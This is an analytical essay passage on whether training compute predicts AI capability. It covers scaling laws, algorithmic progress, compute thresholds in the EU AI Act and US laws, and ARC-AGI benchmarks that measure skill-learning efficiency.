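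Ord's measure of accuracy may also understate what the compute achieved. In his main example, a millionfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 6 to 3, which he counts as doubling the accuracy. The same change raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token from 0.25 per cent to 5 per cent, a 20-fold improvement. That is still a small return on a millionfold increase, but its size depends on how accuracy is measured.

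A small fall in average loss can also hide a large gain on the tokens that matter most. Suppose one token in a hundred of a mathematical proof depends on getting the reasoning right, and a smaller model has a 10 per cent chance of getting each of these tokens right, while a larger model has a 90 per cent chance. The average loss falls by only 0.022, or about 1 per cent if the loss was 2. But if the proof has five of these tokens, the larger model gets them all right 59 per cent of the time, and the smaller one only once in 100,000 attempts.

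Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, reports that greatly enlarging a model improves it most on rare features of its training data. She regards this as waste, because developers use a great deal of compute to learn a very small fraction of the data. But if the rare cases include the steps that decide whether a proof or program works, this finding helps explain why models became much more useful even though their loss fell only slightly.

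Ord thinks progress has been impressive for the time it took, but not for the resources it used. In his view, early advocates of scaling saw that a large company could afford to spend thousands of times more, and that the benefits might justify the cost. A system that could replace more than half of human labour would be worth a very expensive training run. This is compatible with compute being a good predictor, because improvements can require very large increases in compute and still follow a regular pattern.

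### From loss to ability

Particular abilities are much harder to predict than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on using smaller models' performance to predict how larger models would perform on specific tasks. They found that scaling was predictable in only 39 per cent of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern. Hooker notes that code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while some other abilities have improved much more erratically.

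Averages can be misleading even before anyone tests a model's abilities. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 transformers with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP each and tracked how the gaps in error between different kinds of test text changed with scale. They warn that a smooth trend in average error can hide large differences between the groups that make up the average. A developer could correctly forecast the average error of its next model and still misjudge how well it will handle a particular kind of writing.

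The claim that compute predicts ability can be tested only if it is specific. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that experiments could refute the claim that error falls as a power of compute. They do not think experiments could refute the claim that new abilities appear as error falls, because the second claim does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Its supporters can count any new ability as a success and say that any missing ability needs more compute.

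Some of the irregularity comes from the tests. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, measures progress only within a limited range of difficulty. Both the original GPT and GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is far more capable. Models that improve steadily can therefore appear to make no progress for years and then improve suddenly.

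Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, corrected for this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The researchers then looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 actual scores. They did not use compute in this fit, so the resulting scale can serve as an independent test of whether compute predicts ability.

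Compute predicts ability well when the training method stays the same. Ho and colleagues examined three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and fitted a straight line to ability against the logarithm of training compute. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of ability. That is more than a third of the gap between GPT-4, which scores 1.60, and GPT-5, which scores 2.65 at its high setting. Twelve models are a small sample, but the finding fits Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the log of resources.

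The same scale allows a better answer to Ord. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time it takes a person) that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with their ability score. Combining this with the average Llama slope suggests that 70 times the compute lets a model complete tasks about 14 times as long. Under the simple scaling law, the same increase reduces its loss by only 19 per cent. The estimate of 14 times is rough, because it combines fits from different sets of models, and the individual Llama slopes would give anything from 7 to 23 times. Even so, the same increase in compute can look almost worthless when progress is measured by loss but quite valuable when it is measured by time horizon.

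### Why the same FLOP count buys more each year

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. This algorithmic progress includes better network designs, training procedures and data. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, pointed out that its gains multiply with those from better hardware. If chips deliver twice as many operations for the same money and a new method needs half as many to reach a given performance, that performance costs a quarter as much.

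*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely cited estimate for language models. It used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at text prediction halved about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* later measured progress by the ability score instead, separately for the most capable models of each period and for those with the most efficient training methods.

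| Source | What it compares | Annual fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most efficient training methods | 9-fold | 3- to 40-fold |

The ranges are wide partly because compute and algorithms improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Using families of models trained in the same way helps, but the estimate depends heavily on which family is used. The compute needed by the most capable models fell an estimated fourfold a year using the slope from Llama 2, and twentyfold using the slope from Llama 3.1. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

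This uncertainty grows when people compare models from different years. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, a training run would match one from three years earlier that used about 22 times as much compute. If it improves sixfold a year, the run would match one that used more than 200 times as much. A FLOP count is therefore a poor guide to capability without the date of the training run, and even with the date, converting between years is very uncertain.

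### Do better algorithms need more compute?

These conversions assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by starting with a small modern transformer and removing its improvements, such as newer ways of stabilising training or telling the network where each word appears. Most reduced the compute needed by less than half, and together they reduced it less than tenfold. Adding estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better data, brought the total to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier research had estimated between 2012 and 2023.

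They attribute most of the difference to the move from the LSTM, an older design for processing sequences, to the transformer. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimated that even an early transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Dividing compute better between model size and data, following Chinchilla, added another factor of 3.7. In all, they reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. These two changes, which both matter more at larger scales, accounted for 88 per cent of it on a log scale.

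If this is right, Ord was wrong to assume that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for scaling by a constant factor and leave the exponent unchanged, because the transformer improved the exponent. Some of the progress that researchers usually credit to algorithms would also be due to compute, since someone who invented the transformer but could run only small experiments would have gained little from it.

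The rate of algorithmic progress can also depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, a design they estimate needs half as much compute as an ordinary transformer. The efficiency of these models improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

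The largest gains in this reconstruction are extrapolations. The models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would therefore grow into a large one at 2023 compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues found little research on how best to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

Even if the measurements are correct, the direction of causation is unclear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs, but suggests that this may be because developers were scaling up compute. Researchers with little compute would have had no reason to look for methods that work only at large scales, and no way to test them. They might have found methods that work well at small scales instead. This resembles Hooker's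 hardware lottery, except that the amount of compute, rather than the type of chip, influences which methods succeed.

### Small models that beat large ones

In her 2024 essay, Hooker collected cases in which a small model outperforms a much larger one. The number in each model's name gives its parameters in billions. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Hooker also looked at the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Over about two years, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59 per cent to 77.15 per cent, and a growing number of large models scored below the best small one.

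Hooker returned to these examples in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, which argues that the relationship between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. She expects future gains to come from computation done while a system is answering, training data that developers can generate and adjust, and better ways for people to work with AI. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach (2026) observed that the largest technology companies were committing another $500 billion to AI hardware when the essay appeared, so Hooker would be either early to an important insight or very publicly wrong.

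The cases show that more parameters do not guarantee a better model. They are weaker evidence about compute, because training a small model can take more compute than training a large one, as it did for Qwen3-8B compared with GPT-3. An 8-billion-parameter model that outperforms one of GPT-3's size may therefore have used more compute and used it better.

The leaderboard comparison also sets the best small model against every large one. That small model will usually beat some badly trained or outdated large models, even if size helps a great deal when all else is equal. A better test would compare the best small model with the best large model released in the same month. Public rankings also reward developers who prepare specifically for the tests, and the scores alone do not show how much of the rise came from this.

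Some small models get part of their ability from larger ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on text generated by a more capable "teacher". The student's training FLOP does not include the compute used to produce the teacher, so the student looks more efficient than it would if it had been trained without one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates of algorithmic progress for this reason.

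Hooker's broader point holds despite these objections. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, or giving it access to a search engine, can make it much more useful with little or no additional training compute. Two models with equal FLOP counts can therefore differ greatly in ability.

### GPT-5 and the move to reasoning models

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high setting, a gap equal to about a year's progress among leading models. Within a Llama family, the same gain would take about 28 times the compute. Ranking the two OpenAI models by training compute would therefore probably put them in the wrong order.

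GPT-5 is one of the reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka names reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as a main focus of development in 2025, although he says the first stage of training remains the foundation. *AI in 2025* suggests that companies could not afford to scale up both stages at once. Because the new techniques required a lot of trial and error, it made sense to learn them on smaller models at a tenth of the cost.

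Some of the gain came from computation that a training total leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in compute in the first stage of training, but made each answer substantially more expensive. A developer can also adjust how long one of these models reasons, so a single trained model has several levels of ability but only one training total. The ability scores therefore list Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, with the length of reasoning it was allowed.

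Combining training and inference compute into one measure requires deciding how many answers to count, and the right number is not obvious. Training makes up nearly all of the total for a single question, but inference may be the larger part if the total covers every question users ask over the model's lifetime. In that case, the measure would rate a model as more intelligent as people used it more.

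GPT-5 does not show that larger training runs have stopped improving models, because a model trained with the same new methods and more compute might have done better. When the industry turned its attention to inference at the end of 2024, *Is AI progress slowing down?* argued that it was too early to conclude that model scaling was over, and that industry leaders' changing opinions were a good reason not to trust their forecasts.

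### What kind of proxy is compute?

Over the longer run, the ability of the best models has risen with the compute used to train them. Ability grew by about 0.55 units a year on the scale developed by Ho and colleagues, while the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year. When the researchers projected the trend in ability forward from September 2024, their forecast for the following year was only slightly too low, despite the arrival of reasoning models. They estimate that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year without any growth in compute (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5). If the central estimate is right, growth in compute accounts for a little under half of the improvement.

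Compute can predict progress that it didn't cause, because companies that buy more chips also tend to hire more researchers and collect better data. This doesn't make forecasts worse as long as all of these grow together. It becomes a problem when they stop growing together, as apparently happened with GPT-5, or when someone concludes that buying chips alone would have produced the same progress.

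Computing power predicts what a system can do in much the same way that a fuel bill predicts how warm a house is. The bill is a good guide if one knows the boiler and the insulation, but it becomes misleading after the owner replaces either of them. A thermometer responds to the temperature, whatever heats the house. Similarly, a FLOP count is informative within one family of models, where the design stays the same, but misleading in a comparison between a 2020 model and a 2026 one, because nearly everything else has changed.

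Benchmarks measure what a system does more directly than computing power does. But the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues combined lean towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that the scores may not reflect real-world ability. Their work is good evidence that compute predicts performance on tests of this kind, but it cannot show whether compute also predicts how well a system handles tasks unlike anything it has learned from.

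## Why do laws count computing operations, and what else could they count?

Regulators have to decide which AI developers to supervise before anyone knows how well their next models will work. Several laws base this decision partly on the number of operations used in training, so they are a practical test of whether compute is a good enough proxy for ability.

### The current thresholds

Regulators applying the EU's AI Act use two thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model. The lower one helps them decide whether a model is "general-purpose". Under guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission considers whether a model took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, whether it can generate language, images or video, and whether it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's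 Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission accepts that some models below this threshold will qualify and some above it will not. A weather model above the threshold, for example, would probably not qualify because it has one defined task. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is just above the threshold. This is the closest EU law comes to treating compute as a sign of general ability, but a high FLOP count is not enough for a model to qualify.

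The higher level is 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it has them if its training took more computation than this. These capabilities are ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *Recital 111* page. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the threshold, while the 70-billion-parameter version reaches about 63 per cent of it. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but didn't change the threshold. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has no amendments between Article 50 and Article 56.

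According to the recital, developers should count the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as for the first stage of training. A developer that trains a small model on text written by a larger one would therefore count the compute used to write that text. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the larger model.

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a developer whose model crosses the higher threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. The developer can still try to show that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

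In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. States have since passed their own laws, including New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ operations, while Illinois' SB 315 includes a test based on the developer's revenue.

### The case for counting compute

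Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. One reason is that a developer can estimate training compute in advance, so the law can require strong security during training, when a thief could already copy the model. A test of the model's abilities would come too late to trigger this requirement.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than benchmark scores. If the design and training method stay the same, a developer that uses less compute to avoid the law gets a weaker model. But a developer could make a model do badly on a benchmark without making it any less capable.

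Outsiders can also check the figure. An NVIDIA A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week, so reaching 10²⁵ takes about 1,000 of them running for a year. Many developers rent their chips, and the owner can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data.

Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would cost about $7 million to rent, and those for a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $70 million. These estimates assume a low rental price and leave out staff and earlier experiments. A threshold at either level exempts most universities and small companies, but this protection weakens over time because the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost about $700,000 after seven years.

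Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute is linked to prediction error, prediction error to ability, and ability to risk, but each link is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

They therefore recommend compute as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger fairly cheap duties, such as notification and testing, and the test results should then determine which costly safeguards a developer needs. Regulators in other fields already work this way. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it is.

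### The case against

Hooker concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds, as governments had designed them, were likely to fail. She points out that no government had explained why it set its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak memorised private data, but these problems also appear in models far below either threshold. Governments seem more worried about dangers that have yet to appear, such as help with biological weapons, but researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will emerge at a given scale.

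A FLOP count also leaves out much of what makes a model safe or dangerous. If two models took the same compute to train but only one had safety training, a compute threshold would put them in the same risk category.

Another objection is that better methods make any fixed compute threshold obsolete. At the rates of algorithmic progress in the previous section, matching the performance of a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take about 3 × 10²³ to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. Hooker argues that fixed limits suit quantities that change slowly, such as birth weight, which doctors use to decide which babies need extra care. The relationship between compute and performance changes much faster.

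Training totals also exclude inference compute, which is used when a model runs. Hooker cites an estimate that techniques such as producing many answers and keeping the best can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold, might perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

The counting rules are also incomplete. Hooker notes that policies do not say whether to count all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters or only the active ones. For Trinity Large, the standard formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the 13 billion active parameters and 4.1 × 10²⁵ with all 400 billion. Only the larger figure would cross the EU threshold, but the smaller one is closer to the Act's wording, which refers to the computation actually used in training.

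The 2023 executive order had a different loophole. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, such as DNA, so a developer could have avoided it by keeping biological data below half of the total. The lower threshold may also have been too low, because the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing to pose a clearly greater risk than earlier models.

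Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the dangers that concern them, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. The EU similarly sets its poverty line at 60 per cent of median income. A relative threshold would stay up to date, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them. The number of models to examine would also depend on how many were released. If the number of small models doubled, the top 5 per cent would include nearly twice as many models, even though none had become more dangerous.

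### Which objections defeat a filter?

Hooker's objections would be decisive against using a FLOP count to define how capable or dangerous a model is. Using the count as a filter, to select models for closer examination, requires less accuracy. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, because a regulator may then never examine it. If the filter flags a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and can contest the result.

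A filter would flag both of the two models with different safety training, and testing could then tell them apart. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute, so ranking models by compute would put them in the wrong order. A filter still works if both are above the threshold. Unclear counting rules are a practical problem that better drafting could largely solve.

The lack of a reason for choosing exactly 10²⁵ is also a limited objection, since any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. The objection becomes serious if nobody can say even roughly where the danger begins. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this point is highly uncertain, and treat the threshold as a precaution that regulators should revise as they learn more.

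Efficient small models are a more serious problem for a filter because training them can take too little computing power to trigger it. How serious depends on what the law is meant to catch. If it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold would cover many more small companies and university groups, and regulators might not be able to supervise them all.

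If the aim is to catch the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act this way because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission also says it may update the threshold so that it still singles out those models. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so a threshold equal to the largest training run in one year would be about a sixteenth of the largest run two years later. On this reading, the main problem with a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be that it flags too many models.

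A compute threshold also fails as a filter if inference compute makes a model below it dangerous. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements made after training. They doubted that these improvements would let a model skip several generations of scaling, but they wrote before reasoning models became common. The tenfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues cite for the move to reasoning models would use up the whole margin. Users can also keep using more inference compute after a model's release, so no fixed margin can cover every case.

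Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the training-compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. To do this it needs evidence other than training compute, and the Act lists what it should consider.

### What else could laws count?

The list in Annex XIII includes a model's number of parameters, the amount and quality of its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark performance, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Commission can amend the list without new legislation, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*. The table also includes revenue, which Illinois uses. Heim and Koessler discuss several of the weaknesses in the last column, and the others follow from who keeps the records.

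| Measure | Who can measure it | When | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Developer | Before training | Remove the less useful parameters afterwards |
| Training data | Developer | Before training | Use less but better data, since quality has no standard measure |
| Kinds of input and output | Developer, then anyone with access | Before training | Release separate models for text, images and sound |
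| Autonomy and tools | Developer and its customers | Mostly after release | Leave customers to connect the tools |
| Users | Developer or distributor | After release | Sell through a reseller that counts as one business user |
| Revenue | Company accountants | After sales begin | Move AI development into a separate company |
| Capability evaluations | Developer or outside testers | During and after training | Choose easy tests, or make the model underperform |

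Parameters and data are poor replacements for compute because training compute already depends on both. They could still help regulators find models that used little compute but very good data, if someone developed a reliable way to measure data quality.

Laws can also count users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. This is a sensible way to find models whose errors would affect many people. But the number of users is a poor measure of intelligence, since a simple model can be popular, and this test would miss a dangerous model that a developer used only internally or that someone stole before release.

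A developer's revenue shows whether it can afford to comply. A revenue threshold can spare a small company that trains an efficient model, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has spent heavily on training and has nothing to sell yet. A law could combine revenue with a compute threshold to limit the burden on small developers, but revenue alone would be a weak guide to a model's ability.

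Capability evaluations come closest to measuring what regulators care about. In a preliminary ranking, Heim and Koessler rate the correlation between evaluations and risk as medium to high, compared with medium for training compute. But they also rate evaluations as much easier to get around. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the result. A failed test also does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt or tool might have brought it out, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to look for one.

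Regulators could reduce this problem by having outside testers choose the tasks and keep them secret until the evaluation. Testers would need enough access to the model to bring out its full abilities, and regulators would need staff who could judge the work. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that regulators might lack this expertise and that independent testing was still immature. They therefore suggested using compute to decide which models to test, and using the test results to decide which safeguards to require.

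## What if intelligence is the efficiency of learning new skills?

A capability test measures what a model can do but not how it learned to do it. A system that practised on a million similar problems can get the same score as one that worked out the answer from three examples. François Chollet thinks the second system has shown far more intelligence, because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. By that definition, using more computing power to learn a skill would not make a system more intelligent.

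### Reward, efficiency and scarcity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out a mathematical definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine placing an agent, π, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, and adding up its rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. By this measure, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it earns high rewards across all computable environments, with simple ones counting most. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment.

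The formula does not account for the amount of computation an agent uses. Under it, two agents that collect the same rewards are equally intelligent even if one does a million times as many calculations before each move, because the environment does not change until the agent acts. Slow learning can still lower the score, because an agent may miss rewards while learning how to get them.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet put the cost of learning into the definition. Slightly simplified, his formula is:

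intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill the system has to reach on a task, and ω is how much the evaluator values that skill.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of experience that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The formula adds up the results for all such curricula.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution goes beyond what the system could have got by fitting its training cases.
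- P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant experience it gained.

By this definition, a system is intelligent if it becomes skilled at tasks that differ from its past ones, while starting with little relevant knowledge and needing little experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. The first scores 50 times as high, because its skill is divided by 20, the sum of its knowledge and experience, while the other's is divided by 1,000. If the test cases only repeat the training cases, generalisation difficulty is zero, and so is the score, however well the system performs.

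This formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, since nobody knows how to quantify all the knowledge a person or a language model has that is relevant to a task. The result also depends on which tasks the evaluator chooses.

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited processing power and must respond in real time and accept tasks nobody prepared it for. His definition differs most sharply from Legg and Hutter's in how it treats AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI gets the highest possible score on their formula, but Wang's definition excludes it because it relies on unlimited computation. On his view, giving a system more computing power may improve its answers without making it more intelligent.

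### Puzzles designed to defeat practice

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few (usually three) pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain that the puzzles assume only "core knowledge", such as simple arithmetic and the idea of an object, which children usually have before the age of four. This is a practical way to avoid measuring prior knowledge, because everyone who takes the test should already have what it requires. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

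Memorised answers don't help because every puzzle has a different rule, and three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. But the design did not prevent brute force. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by having a computer try combinations of hand-written operations.

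ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format but required longer reasoning. A puzzle may need several rules in sequence, or contain symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to work out. People took about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Longer solutions also make brute-force search much harder. If a program has 100 operations to choose from, there are a million possible three-step solutions but a trillion six-step ones. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, competition entrants have only $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents a puzzle.

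ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures.

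The designers checked each game for shortcuts. They had automated players press buttons at random for up to a million steps, and required that these players beat no level after the first. They also checked that each game was new by comparing it with others. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two people finished every level. This is what ARC Prize means when it claims that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. It does not mean that a typical person can solve all of them.

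### Counting moves

The score for a level compares the number of moves the AI made with a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If people need 10 moves and the AI needs 20, it scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, the formula gives 1 per cent. The designers squared the ratio because they thought half marks for twice as many moves would be too generous. In official testing, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of moves on a level, so a model that needed 100 would score nothing.

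Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one-fifteenth of the score and the last five-fifteenths. A model that finishes only the first three levels, each in twice the human number of moves, gets 25 per cent of the credit for those levels. Together they are worth six-fifteenths of the score, so the model gets 10 per cent for the game. A low score can therefore mean that a model learned nothing, or that it learned a fair amount slowly and then got stuck.

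The designers intended the number of moves to stand for several resources, including data, time, compute and risk. It is a good proxy for data and risk, since every move reveals something about the game and may end in failure. It is a poor proxy for compute because the rules do not count reasoning steps or the use of software tools. As in Legg and Hutter's definition, the game in ARC-AGI-3 waits while the player thinks, and longer thinking does not lower the score.

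### Had the models already practised?

Keeping the test puzzles hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on puzzles of the same kind. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a model could invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and then train on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, until few hidden ones were very different from those the model had practised on.

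ARC Prize found evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was familiar with its puzzles. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or its colours, but in its reasoning the model identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They could not tell whether this was deliberate, or how much it had raised the score.

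The colours are good evidence that the model knew the format, but much weaker evidence that it had practised on millions of puzzles. Hundreds of ARC puzzles are public, and the model could have learned the colours from web pages that discuss them.

When ARC-AGI-2 appeared, all the language models scored lower than they had on ARC-AGI-1, including those that had done well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde argues that if these models had learned to reason in general, their success should have carried over. But people take ten times as long on the newer puzzles, so a system with a real but limited ability to reason would also have done worse.

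ARC Prize responded by keeping most of ARC-AGI-3 hidden. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so practising on the public set should help less.

### From under 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent

The table gives scores on hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. At launch, every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent. Six months later, one scored 99.9 per cent in one of ARC Prize's two test conditions.

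| Model | Date in 2026 | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | March | ARC Prize's standard | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | March | ARC Prize's standard | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | ARC Prize's standard | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | ARC Prize's standard | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | ARC Prize's standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | ARC Prize's standard | 62.7% |
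| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

The early failures on ARC-AGI-3 looked like failures to learn. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two models that scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth move that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, then applied the same idea to the second level and never recovered.

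But the models may have had more trouble seeing the games than learning them. People saw a picture, while the models received 4,096 numbers. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in different formats. With the raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves and failed. With an image, it needed 12 to 24 moves, and only 6 when it could also write programs and had a description of the layout. The human baseline was about 10. Banwait tested each format only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the differences are very large.

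The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reached the opposite conclusion about perception. A team at Duke University had built a harness, software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, and the paper took this as clear evidence that the format was not holding models back. However, the harness let the model write code to process what it had seen, which may have compensated for the format. On another game, Opus scored zero with and without the harness.

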